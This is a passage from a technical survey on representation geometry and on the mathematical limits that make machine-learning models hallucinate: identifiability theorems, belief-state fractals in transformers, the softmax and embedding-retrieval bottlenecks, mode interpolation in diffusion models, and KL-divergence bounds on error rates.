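The stricter test improved on the original, but the best result came from dropping part of the Gaussian target. The results are averages of three runs on one dataset, and the differences are small. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) lists other recent proposals that replace the Gaussian, for example with a uniform distribution over a sphere. It notes that these proposals abandon the flat space LeJEPA's proof assumes, so the theorem does not cover them.

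A later theorem gives the Gaussian a different justification. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, suppose that hidden variables z, such as an object's position and speed, generate each observation through an unknown function. Each variable is an independent standard Gaussian, and a second view of the same scene has the values

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. If a representation has as many dimensions as there are hidden variables, follows an isotropic Gaussian and makes the two views as similar as possible, it must equal the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection.

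The proof uses polynomials suited to the Gaussian to split each coordinate of the representation into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. The part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ between the two views. With ρ = 0.9, a linear coordinate has a correlation of 0.9 and a purely quadratic one only 0.81, so any curvature makes the representations of the two views less similar. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same between views, only the Gaussian guarantees linear recovery.

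A rotation can still mix the variables, so a single coordinate may combine position and speed (*DSReg*, 2026). *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that the Gaussian is not always the only suitable distribution when the hidden variables lie on a curved surface. The direction an object faces, for example, lies on a circle. Nobody can check whether the variables behind photographs of the real world are independent Gaussians.

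### Beliefs with a predictable shape

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by building the source of the data themselves. In a hidden Markov process, an unseen state changes at random from step to step, and each state produces visible outputs with fixed probabilities. An ideal observer's belief state is the list of probabilities of the hidden states, given all outputs so far. Researchers can then use information theory to determine exactly what a representation should keep about the past, and geometry to predict what shape the representation should have.

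Take a process with two hidden states, A and B. State A outputs 1 with probability 0.9, and B does so with probability 0.1. After each output, the process keeps its state with probability 0.7 and switches with probability 0.3. Let b be the probability that the process is in state A before the next output. If that output is 1, Bayes' rule and the possible switch give

b_new = 0.3 + 0.4 · 0.9b / (0.1 + 0.8b).

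An output of 0 has the mirror-image effect. Starting from b = 0.5, the belief after two outputs is:

| Outputs, in order | b | Probability that the next output is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.678 | 0.643 |
| 0, 1 | 0.629 | 0.603 |
| 1, 0 | 0.371 | 0.397 |
| 0, 0 | 0.322 | 0.357 |

The past affects future outputs only through the hidden state, so b is a sufficient summary of the past. It is also minimal, because the next output is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.8b, which differs for any two values of b.

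The formula also predicts where beliefs can fall. After an output of 0, b always lies between 0.320 and 0.376, and after an output of 1, between 0.624 and 0.680. The upper band also has a gap, because b is between 0.624 and 0.638 if the last two outputs were 0 and then 1, and between 0.675 and 0.680 if both were 1. Each earlier output splits the bands again, so the possible beliefs form a fractal with gaps at every scale.

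In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues looked for such a shape in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained a small one to predict the outputs of a process with three hidden states. Each belief about this process is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the correct beliefs. Plotting the mapped activations showed the fractal, which had become clearer during training.

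In the two-state example, the belief is just a rescaled prediction of the next output, so any accurate model must contain it. A better test needs two beliefs that give the same prediction for the next output but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues also used a process like this, in which every third bit depends on the two random bits before it. The network distinguished such beliefs too, but the researchers had to combine activations from several layers to see this.

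No theorem shows that a transformer must store the full belief at each step, because it can look back at earlier outputs. In 2025, Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues found that looking back in this way affects the geometry. The first attention layer gathers information from earlier positions in parallel, so it can't update a belief one output at a time. It produces a distorted version of the predicted shape, which later layers refine.

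In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a pretrained language model, Llama-3.2, rather than a purpose-built network. They gave it long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. As the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the model's activations traced a smooth curve, and varying the spread produced another.

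The curvature affects attempts to change the model's predictions. Moving the activations in a straight line from those for a mean of 300 towards those for 700 shifted the predictions to around 500 at the halfway point, but made them much too spread out. Moving along the curve kept the spread closer to its original value. Linear probes identified the mean with up to 99% accuracy, but a probe trained on one part of the curve worked only near that part. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that a single direction encodes the variable everywhere.

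This evidence is weaker than the fractal in one respect: Sarfati and colleagues knew which two quantities the model had to infer but had not predicted how the curves would bend, whereas Shai and colleagues knew the exact shape of the beliefs before they looked. Both teams generated their own data, so they could compare the model with the truth.

We can't make this comparison for ordinary text, because nobody knows the hidden states behind it or the probabilities of moving between them, and very different sets of states could fit the same text. We can look for curves and clusters in a language model's activations, but we can't calculate the belief an ideal reader would hold after a given paragraph.

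### Does good performance fix the geometry?

If every accurate model had to arrange its representation in the same way, we could infer the geometry from performance alone. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the observable distribution determines it. For the last layer of a language model, there is a theorem of this kind. Such a model gives the next token y, after the text x, a probability proportional to

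exp(f(x)·g(y)),

where f(x) is the final representation of the text and g(y) is a vector for the token. Comparing y with a reference token y₀ removes the constant of proportionality:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose that a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. The right-hand sides must then agree for every token. If f(x) has M dimensions, we can choose M tokens and collect the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the second model to get L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

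f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

The two representations are therefore the same up to an invertible linear map. The main premise, called diversity, is that the vectors span all M dimensions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider this premise easy to satisfy for a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

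A linear map preserves only some of the geometric properties above. If two classes are linearly separable in one model, they are linearly separable in the other. But the map can squeeze the representation in one direction until the margin is tiny, or turn an isotropic cloud into a thin ellipse. Identical outputs therefore don't determine margins, capacity, uniformity or isotropy. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, some properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. One such property is the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest".

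Two separately trained models never have exactly the same output distribution, and the theorem fails badly when the match is only approximate. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while no linear map relates their representations. In their construction, each label has a cluster of representations, and the second model has the same clusters in a different order. Making the label vectors longer raises the probability of the most likely label towards 1 in both models, so their outputs become almost identical, but the clusters do not move. In a simulation, raising the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear similarity, which is 1 when a linear map relates the representations exactly, stayed at or below 0.001.

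This is possible because KL divergence gives almost no weight to unlikely outcomes. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion, the difference adds only about 0.00001 nats to the divergence. But the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 13.8, and the representations have to account for that difference.

Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in networks they trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another, between the cars and the horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but their linear similarity was only 0.55. This pair shows that equally good models can differ in geometry. It doesn't show that nearly identical models do, because the KL divergence between the two was about 1.1. In a separate experiment on artificial data,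 wider networks learned more similar representations.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a measure of closeness that does control the geometry. It compares the models' logits, the scores f(x)·g(y) before conversion into probabilities, so unlikely tokens count in full. A small logit distance guarantees a high linear similarity. KL divergence bounds this distance only if every probability is at least some τ > 0:

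(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (ln τ)²/τ) · KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000. Even at that maximum, a KL divergence of 0.001 nats only guarantees that the squared distance is below about 23,000. The difference matters when developers train a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher), usually by minimising KL divergence. In the image experiments, students trained this way could match their teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read in the teacher. Students trained to match logits preserved these concepts better.

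These theorems concern only the last layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend the result to earlier layers when the rest of the network hardly distorts distances. If it stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the earlier representations of two perfectly trained models with identical outputs match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). The error shrinks slowly as the distortion falls, and the square root is still 0.14 when L = 0.01. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test.

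They also separate two meanings of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if retraining produces the same one each time, and structurally identifiable if it matches the variables that generated the data. Structural identifiability is much harder to establish. For example, an earlier theorem shows that contrastive learning recovers the true variables up to a rotation, but only if the alterations to the images affect those variables in a particular symmetric way. Nobody can check this condition without already knowing the variables.

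### Fractured and entangled representations

In 2025, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued that networks trained in the usual way may have badly organised representations even when their outputs are perfect. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture by turning a pixel's coordinates into its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others of the same design to draw the same pictures, using gradient descent, the standard method.

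The two kinds of network drew almost the same skull, but they responded differently to changes in their weights. In the bred network, changing one weight could open the skull's mouth or close an eye while leaving the rest of the picture coherent. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in unrelated places. Kumar and colleagues call a representation fractured if it computes one regularity, such as left-right symmetry, separately in several places, and entangled if unrelated features interfere with one another. They hypothesise that large models have the same faults, which would make them worse at generalising and learning new things.

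The experiment proves that correct outputs don't guarantee good internal organisation, at least for these networks. It is weak evidence about large models. A model trained on millions of pictures might gain from reusing a computation, but a network that draws a single picture does not. The bred networks also had a very different history, since people had selected their ancestors for other pictures.

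Looking at one neuron at a time may also make a representation seem more entangled than it is. When a representation is unique only up to a linear map, every neuron can mix all the underlying variables, and a suitable change of coordinates can undo the mixing. Nelson and colleagues undid it with independent component analysis, a standard method that looks for statistically independent directions. On several benchmarks, the method separated the variables in an ordinary autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) about as well as some of the best specialised models. In a large model of microscope images, it separated biological differences between cells from differences between laboratory batches. But a change of coordinates cannot repair a fractured representation, because the network would still compute the same regularity in several separate places.

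## Geometric proofs that a model must fail

To prove that a representation is adequate, we need to know where new inputs will fall, but the geometric measures above mostly describe points already in a sample. Inadequacy can be easier to prove. If a task needs more room than a representation has, the model will fail however much data it trains on, and we can sometimes show this from the model's design alone.

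### Too few dimensions

A language model's logit for a token t, as above, is the dot product of the final representation h and the token's vector w_t. If we also allow a constant b_t for each token, the log probability is

log p(t|h) = w_t·h + b_t − c(h),

where c(h) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose we write these values in a table with a row for every text and a column for every token. The rank of a table is the number of rows that we can't build from the others by scaling and adding. If h has d dimensions, the first term contributes at most d to the rank and the other two at most 1 each, so the rank is at most d + 2. If the true log probabilities form a table of higher rank, no choice of weights can reproduce them. Zhilin Yang and colleagues named this limit the softmax bottleneck in 2017.

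For example, suppose that for each of 50,000 tokens there is a text after which that token has a probability of 0.9 and the other tokens share the rest equally. This table has rank 50,000, so an exact match needs at least 49,998 dimensions, while the smallest GPT-2 has 768. But two dimensions are enough to give the right token a probability of 0.9 after each of these texts. We can place the token vectors around a circle, point each text's representation at its token and adjust the representation's length. The only errors are then in how the model divides the remaining 10%. The bottleneck therefore guarantees that some probabilities are wrong, but not that the model will state more falsehoods.

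Dimension also limits retrieval, which many systems use to find documents for a language model to answer from. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, studied retrievers that turn each document and each query into one vector of length 1. The retriever returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest dot products with the query's. Suppose that for every set of k documents out of n, some query scores all of them at least 2γ above every other document. Weller and colleagues prove that the number of such sets is then at most

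(1 + 1/γ)ᵈ.

For any two different sets, with queries u and u′, some document i is only in the first set and some document j is only in the second. Query u scores i above j by at least 2γ, and u′ scores j above i by at least 2γ, so (u − u′)·(vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ. The vector vᵢ − vⱼ has length at most 2, so u and u′ are at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Dividing the volume of the large ball by that of a small one gives the bound.

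With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the minimum number of dimensions is:

| Documents | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest embeddings in research have about 4,096.

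The result depends on the margin. If no margin is required, four dimensions are enough to return every possible pair from any number of documents. A classical construction gives each document its own angle t and the vector (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)/√2. For the documents at angles r and s, the function (1 − cos(t − r))(1 − cos(t − s)) is zero at r and s and positive at every other angle. Apart from a constant, it is a weighted sum of the four coordinates, so a query with the opposite weights ranks that pair first. But if the documents are evenly spaced, the smallest gap in score shrinks with the fourth power of their number. With 100 documents it is only about a millionth, which a real system would lose to noise and rounding.

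Weller and colleagues also fitted the vectors directly to the test queries by gradient descent, with no text involved. For 100 documents and k = 2, this took more than 18 dimensions. They argue that no embedding model can succeed where this procedure fails, but the four-dimensional construction shows that gradient descent missed solutions that exist. They also estimate that 4,096 dimensions would be enough for pairs from about 250 million documents, by extrapolating from a curve fitted to much smaller cases.

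Their dataset, LIMIT, contains 1,000 queries, such as "Who likes apples?", and 50,000 short documents, each listing what one person likes. Each query has two correct documents, and nearly every pair from a group of 46 documents is the answer to some query. The single-vector models struggled to include even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100. On a version with only those 46 documents, the best of these models included less than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 documents and all the queries together, answered every query correctly.

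The theorem doesn't explain these failures. For pairs from 46 documents, it requires only 3 dimensions, and gradient descent directly on the vectors succeeded with 12, whereas the tested models have 1,024 to 4,096. Fine-tuning one model on similar questions raised the share of correct documents in its top ten from almost nothing to 2.8%. The fault must lie in how the models turn text into vectors, and Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the result on 46 documents suggests other weaknesses in the architecture.

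### Does a finite vocabulary limit what a model can express?

A broader claim comes from Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*. The paper assumes that a model's representations lie on a smooth curved surface, or manifold, with k dimensions and treats choosing a token as moving to the nearest of N points on it. A continuous range of meanings then has to fit into a finite vocabulary. According to the main theorem, the average squared distance to the nearest token is at least

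c_k · ν_min · (vol/N)^(2/k),

where vol is the volume of the manifold, ν_min is the lowest density of representations on it, and c_k is a fixed constant for each k.

This bound is wrong as stated. The proof gives an extra factor of vol, which Mabrok absorbs into the constant even though the theorem has already fixed that constant. For a circle with a circumference of 1/4, representations spread evenly around it, and N evenly spaced tokens, the average squared distance is 1/(192N²), but the stated bound is 1/(48N²), four times as large. Restoring the factor of vol corrects the bound in this example.

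Even a corrected bound would apply to only one token at a time. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 2.5 billion two-token sequences, just as a person who lacks a word for something can use a phrase. A large distance between a representation and a token also doesn't mean that the model's statement is false.

Mabrok's second quantity, the expressibility gap, is the share of the manifold on which the two highest logits differ by less than some ε. Mabrok proves that this share grows in proportion to ε when ε is small. In six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the measured exponents were between 0.87 and 1.12, close to the predicted 1. But almost any continuous quantity that can come arbitrarily close to zero scales this way, so the agreement is weak evidence for the manifold. In 40% to 51% of positions, the two logits differed by less than 0.5, so the top token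 was less than 1.65 times as likely as the runner-up. The paper gives no lower bound on hallucination, because such a near-tie is harmless if the two tokens are "big" and "large", and a model can also choose a wrong birthday by a wide margin.

### Outputs between two valid answers

Many image generators and robot controllers turn Gaussian noise z into an output G(z). G is usually continuous, so changing the noise gradually also changes the output gradually. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, consider a robot that has to reach a microwave behind a kitchen island. The robot can go around the left or the right, but every path in between hits the island.

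Suppose that one noise vector produces a left-hand path and another a right-hand path. If we move in a straight line from the first vector to the second, the output changes continuously from left to right, so at some point it must be a path through the island. Nearby noise vectors also produce paths through the island, so the generator has a positive probability of producing an invalid path. More training cannot reduce this probability to zero unless the generator stops producing one of the two routes. Researchers had already applied this argument to image generators, and Soh and Lim apply it to physical actions.

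We can calculate how often this happens if we know a Lipschitz constant L of G, meaning that moving z by a distance r moves the output by at most Lr. Suppose the two groups of valid outputs are a distance D apart and each has probability p.

1. Noise vectors that lead to different groups are at least D/L apart.
2. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a set of noise vectors has probability p, the points within a distance r of it have a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r). Here, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.
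3. If we enlarge the first group's noise vectors by D/L, they still don't overlap with the second group's. Therefore Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + D/L) ≤ 1 − p.
4. Since 1 − p = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)), it follows that Φ⁻¹(p) ≤ −D/2L, so p ≤ Φ(−D/2L).

The remaining probability, 1 − 2p, falls in the gap and is at least

2Φ(D/2L) − 1.

For D = 1 and L = 10, the bound is about 4%. To bring it below 0.1%, L must be about 400. The bound is the best possible, because a generator that multiplies one noise coordinate by L and clips the result to between −D/2 and D/2 reaches it exactly.

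Soh and Lim prove a more general version that covers any number of groups and requires the limit on steepness to hold only for noise vectors of typical length. With D = 1 and L = 10 everywhere, their inequality gives a minimum of about 8.5% for ten equally likely groups and 12.6% for 100. In their tests on small diffusion and flow models, the rate of invalid outputs also rose with the number of groups. However, they had to estimate L numerically. If an estimate from sampled pairs of noise vectors misses the steepest region, it will be too low and the calculated minimum will be too high.

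When a robot has to touch an object without pushing into it, the valid actions form a very thin set. Soh and Lim prove that generators must then map a large region of noise to a small region of outputs. They argue that this helps explain why generating an action in many small steps works well.

### Mode interpolation in diffusion models

Diffusion models, which most image generators use, start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, the direction in which the log probability of the noisy data rises fastest. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on 50,000 numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each cluster. Some of the 100 million numbers they then generated fell between the clusters, where no training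 example lay. An exact sampler would produce fewer than one number in 100 million more than six standard deviations from every cluster's center.

The true score changes abruptly halfway between two clusters, but the network had learned a smoother version. Sampling with the true score instead of the network produced no numbers between the clusters. This is consistent with the argument from continuity, because a continuous sampler can be so steep that it almost never produces a number in the gap.

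The rate of interpolation also depended on the data, falling as the number of training examples grew. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 reduced the number of outputs between it and the second cluster, even though the theoretical minimum for a fixed L rises with distance. The trained network's steepness apparently isn't fixed, so we can't predict its error rate from the clusters' positions alone.

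Aithal and colleagues found similar errors in images. They trained a model on pictures in which a triangle, a square and a pentagon each appeared at most once, and about 5% of its outputs contained the same shape twice. Another model, trained on 5,000 photographs of hands, produced some hands with missing or extra fingers. Interpolation plausibly explains these errors, but the evidence is weaker than for the numbers. The blending would have to happen in the network's internal representation, since a six-fingered hand isn't halfway between two normal hands. For the shapes, the evidence for this is a two-dimensional plot of internal activations, in which the pictures with two squares lay between two groups of valid pictures.

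Errors accumulated when Aithal and colleagues repeatedly retrained models on the models' own outputs. One model started with 25 clusters in a grid and had almost merged them into one by the twentieth generation.

### Why choosing tokens avoids the problem

A language model's probabilities change continuously with its representation, but its output does not. For example, a program can choose between "left" and "right" with equal probability by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and printing "left" if the number is below 0.5 and "right" otherwise. The output jumps from one word to the other at 0.5, with no intermediate output.

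A longer answer could still mix two valid ones. Suppose two people share a name, and their birthdays are 3 July and 14 October. A program that picked the day and the month independently would answer "3 October" or "14 July" half the time. A language model picks the month after writing the day, so it can avoid both mixtures. It usually still gives them small positive probabilities, but no minimum for those probabilities follows from the geometry.

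Soh and Lim suggest using the same device in robots. The system first makes a discrete choice between left and right, and a continuous generator then produces a path on that side. The part that makes the choice must avoid picking a blocked route.

### Details that a measurement destroys

A medical scanner takes measurements, and a program called a decoder reconstructs an image from them. This is an inverse problem. If two different scenes give the same measurement, no decoder can determine which one was scanned.

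Suppose a scanner measures two pixels, one black (0) and one white (1), but records only their average. The scenes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 0.5, and they are √2 (about 1.41) apart. By the triangle inequality, any single reconstruction is at least about 0.71 from one of them. The grey image (0.5, 0.5) is about 0.71 from both, but it isn't a possible scene. A decoder that outputs only realistic scenes must output one of the two, and its error is about 1.41 when it outputs the wrong one.

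*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to real, noisy measurements. The feasible set of a measurement contains every realistic scene that could have produced it, and the set's diameter is the largest distance between two of those scenes. If a decoder's reconstructions are realistic and consistent with the measurement to within the noise level, it can't add a false detail larger than the diameter. But if such a decoder's reconstructions for one measurement all lie within η of each other, where η is less than half the diameter, it will hallucinate a detail of size η on some scene in the feasible set.

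Accuracy is part of the cause. If a decoder always draws a lesion correctly from a certain measurement, it will also draw the lesion when a healthy patient produces the same measurement. Making the decoder insensitive to noise doesn't help, since Iagaru and colleagues prove a similar result for decoders that are too stable. The result for consistent decoders need not apply to a decoder that returns a varied set of reconstructions, such as both of the two-pixel scenes. Otherwise, the remedy is better measurements.

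They also give an algorithm for estimating the diameter. It simulates the measurement for every scene in a dataset, keeps the scenes whose simulated measurements match the actual one to within the noise level, and finds the largest distance between any two of them. The estimate approaches the true diameter from below as the dataset grows, under assumptions about how the scenes are sampled. A large estimate therefore proves that the measurement is ambiguous. The measurement can still be ambiguous when the estimate is small, because the dataset may lack some of the scenes that match it. For example, a dataset of only healthy brains would not include a brain with a tumour that could produce the same measurement.

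An image can look good and still contain such errors. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of an AI method for speeding up MRI scans, in which image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of sequences, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8%, some of which could be mistaken for disease. The study doesn't establish how many of the artefacts were unavoidable in the sense of the theorem.

### The price of realism

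In the two-pixel example, the grey image always has a squared error of 0.5. A decoder that picks one of the two realistic scenes at random has a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 1. Realism has doubled the error. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a related result for uncertainty, which they measure by entropy power:

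N(X|Y) = e^(2h(X|Y)/d) / 2πe.

Here, X is the true image, which has d dimensions, Y is the measurement, and h(X|Y) is the entropy, in nats, that remains in X once we know Y. For a one-dimensional Gaussian, the entropy power is the variance.

Cohen and colleagues define perfect perceptual quality to mean that, for every measurement, the reconstructions X̂ have the same distribution as the true images that could have produced it. Given Y, X̂ and X are then two independent draws from one distribution. By the entropy power inequality, the entropy power of a sum or difference of independent variables is at least the sum of their entropy powers. Therefore

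N(X̂ − X|Y) ≥ 2N(X|Y),

so the uncertainty of the error is at least twice the inherent uncertainty of the problem. For example, if X has a variance of 1 and the scanner adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 1, the variance that remains after the measurement is 0.5. The best single estimate has an error variance of 0.5, and a random draw from the possible images has an error variance of 1.

If the two distributions may differ, the minimum falls from twice the inherent uncertainty towards the inherent uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is more severe in higher dimensions. But their bound depends only on the permitted divergence per dimension, so the added severity comes from holding the total divergence fixed as the number of dimensions grows.

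The theorem's standard for a perfect decoder is stricter than producing realistic images. In the two-pixel example, a decoder that always returned (1, 0) would produce a realistic image every time, but it would fail because the true scene is (0, 1) half the time. The bound is uninformative when the possible images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space of pixels, as researchers often assume for photographs. The entropy power is then zero, so twice the entropy power is also zero.

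Cohen and colleagues compared algorithms for sharpening low-resolution photographs and filling in missing regions, and none combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. Because entropy is hard to estimate for whole images, they used an upper bound calculated from the covariance of the errors. The experiments therefore show that the more realistic methods had more widely spread errors, but they don't measure how many false objects or features those methods added.

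## A generator close enough to a truthful source

A model that imitates a truthful source closely enough can't produce many falsehoods. Let p be the distribution of the source's responses and q the distribution of the model's. Suppose that the source never errs, so p(E) = 0, and that the KL divergence D(p‖q) is k nats per response. Then

q(E) ≤ 1 − e^(−k).

To prove this, replace every response with a note of whether it lies in E or V. By the data-processing inequality, this can't increase the divergence between the two distributions, so

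k ≥ p(E) ln[p(E)/q(E)] + p(V) ln[p(V)/q(V)] = −ln(1 − q(E)).

The first term is zero because p(E) = 0, and solving for q(E) gives the bound. With k = 0.01, the model errs at most 1% of the time, and with k = 1, at most 63%. No better bound is possible in general, because a model that copies the source with probability e^(−k) and otherwise states a falsehood has a divergence of exactly k and reaches the bound.

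Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use the same step to derive a family of inequalities in which the note can be any score between 0 and 1. So if we score each response by the share of its claims that are false, the model's average score is also at most 1 − e^(−k).

For many models, the bound is far too pessimistic. The divergence splits exactly into two parts:

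D(p‖q) = −ln q(V) + D(p‖q_V),

where q_V is the distribution of the model's valid responses. Only −ln q(V) comes from errors, while D(p‖q_V) comes from stating truths in different proportions from the source. Suppose the source writes a date as "14 October" half the time and "October 14" the other half, but the model uses the first form 99% of the time. The model never errs, yet k is 1.61 and the bound is 80%.

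Kalai and Vempala give a more extreme example in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. If any model is changed to output the word "yay" 99% of the time and its usual output otherwise, its error rate drops below 1%, but its log loss rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats. Over a 500-token document, that is only about 0.009 nats per token.

The divergence in the other direction, D(q‖p), would give a stronger guarantee. If it is finite, the model never produces anything that the source couldn't, so its error rate is zero. But log loss doesn't measure D(q‖p), and calculating it would require the source's probability for each of the model's responses.

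### Checking the premises

Text from the internet comes from a source that sometimes errs, so p(E) is positive. The inequality still holds, but it gives a weaker bound. If the source errs 1% of the time and k = 0.01, the model may err up to 3.1% of the time.

Wu and colleagues similarly state that a model within total variation distance ε of a truthful source errs at most ε of the time. However, converting k to total variation distance gives a much weaker bound. Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance by √(k/2), which is 7.1% for k = 0.01, compared with 1% from the direct argument. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives √(1 − e^(−k)), which is tighter than Pinsker's bound only when k exceeds 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018).

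A more serious difficulty is that we can't read k from the log loss. The expected log loss of a model is

H(p) + k,

where H(p) is the entropy of the source, which nobody knows for ordinary text. If a model has a log loss of 1,000 nats on responses of 500 tokens, the source's entropy might be 999.99 nats or 900. To certify an error rate of 1%, we would have to know the entropy to within about one part in 100,000. Bounds on the generalisation gap don't help, because they leave the entropy unknown.

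Comparing models can give a lower bound on k but not an upper bound. If the first model has a log loss of 1,000 nats and a second has 990, then k is at least 10 for the first. To prove that k is small, we would need a lower bound on the entropy. McAllester and Stratos's limit on certifying mutual information also applies to entropy, so a method that works for every possible source usually can't certify more than about 60 nats from a trillion responses. Such a method therefore usually couldn't certify a k below about 940 for the first model.

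Researchers can calculate k when they build the source themselves, as in the controlled experiments of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). When the source is unknown, that paper instead compares the model with the frequencies in the training data. This comparison can mislead, because a model that only repeats its training data at the same frequencies has zero divergence from those frequencies but infinite divergence from the source if the source can produce anything absent from the data.

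The bound also concerns whole responses. The divergence for a response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so small differences add up. The table shows the maximum error rate for three response lengths:

| Excess log loss per token (nats) | 10 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 99.3% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 39.3% | 99.3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 39.3% |
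| 0.00002 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An excess of 0.01 nats per token gives k = 5 for a 500-token response, which makes the bound useless. Certifying a 1% error rate at that length requires an excess of about 0.00002 nats per token. Kalai and Vempala remark that one can't expect a divergence near zero, and a finite training set keeps k especially large for facts that appear only once.

When a model responds to prompts, k is the divergence averaged over the distribution of prompts. The guarantee therefore applies to the average over prompts, and a model that satisfies it can still make frequent errors on a rare prompt.

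The average divergence also changes when users ask different questions. If k = 0.01 for the original distribution of prompts, and no prompt is more than ten times as common among users as in that distribution, the average divergence for users is at most 0.1 and the bound rises to 9.5%. There is no bound for prompts that never occur in the original distribution. If every user sent Kalai and Vempala's example, a prompt asking for the names of the 15 elves of San Salami, the error rate could be very high however small k was.

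### Does optimal prediction hallucinate?

If a model predicts a truthful source perfectly, k is zero and the model never errs. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?* that even an estimator with unlimited capacity and the lowest possible loss can hallucinate, but they define hallucination differently. They assume that the right output depends on a hidden cause that can take several values. An output δ-hallucinates if its probability (or probability density) is at most δ under every value of that cause.

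Suppose a ferry leaves at around 9:00 in summer and 15:00 in winter, with a standard deviation of one hour in each season. The two seasons are equally likely, and the question doesn't mention the season. For squared loss, the best estimate is the mean, which is noon. The density at noon is 0.0044 per hour in either season, compared with 0.40 at the usual departure time. With δ = 0.01, the optimal estimate is therefore a hallucination. This is how three kinds of answer compare:

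| Answer | Expected squared error (hours²) | Chance of a δ-hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| The mean, noon | 10 | 100% |
| Always 9:00 | 19 | 0% |
| A random draw from the true distribution | 20 | 0.6% |

The mean has the lowest squared error because it is never more than about three hours from a usual departure time. A generative model that samples behaves like the last row, which has the highest squared error but almost always gives a plausible time. The 0.6% that this definition counts as hallucinations are unusual times when a ferry could really leave, since the true distribution produces them too.

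Liu, Hu and colleagues extend their theorem to cross-entropy, the log loss used to train language models. In the ferry case with only two possible answers, "9:00" and "15:00", the optimal prediction gives each a probability of 1/2. They treat this pair of probabilities, (1/2, 1/2), as the output, which is far from both valid answers, (1, 0) and (0, 1). But a language model outputs an answer sampled from these probabilities, and both answers are valid. Always choosing the most probable next token would also be safe, because every token chosen this way continues a response that the source could give.

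The theorem therefore applies to systems that output an average, such as a network trained to predict one image under squared loss. It shows that the optimal estimate hallucinates for some distributions, but not that such distributions are common. Liu, Hu and colleagues also derive a minimum probability of hallucination when the positions of the peaks are themselves random. That proof has a gap, because it multiplies the probabilities that the estimate misses each peak as if these events were independent. They aren't, since the estimate is an average of all the positions.

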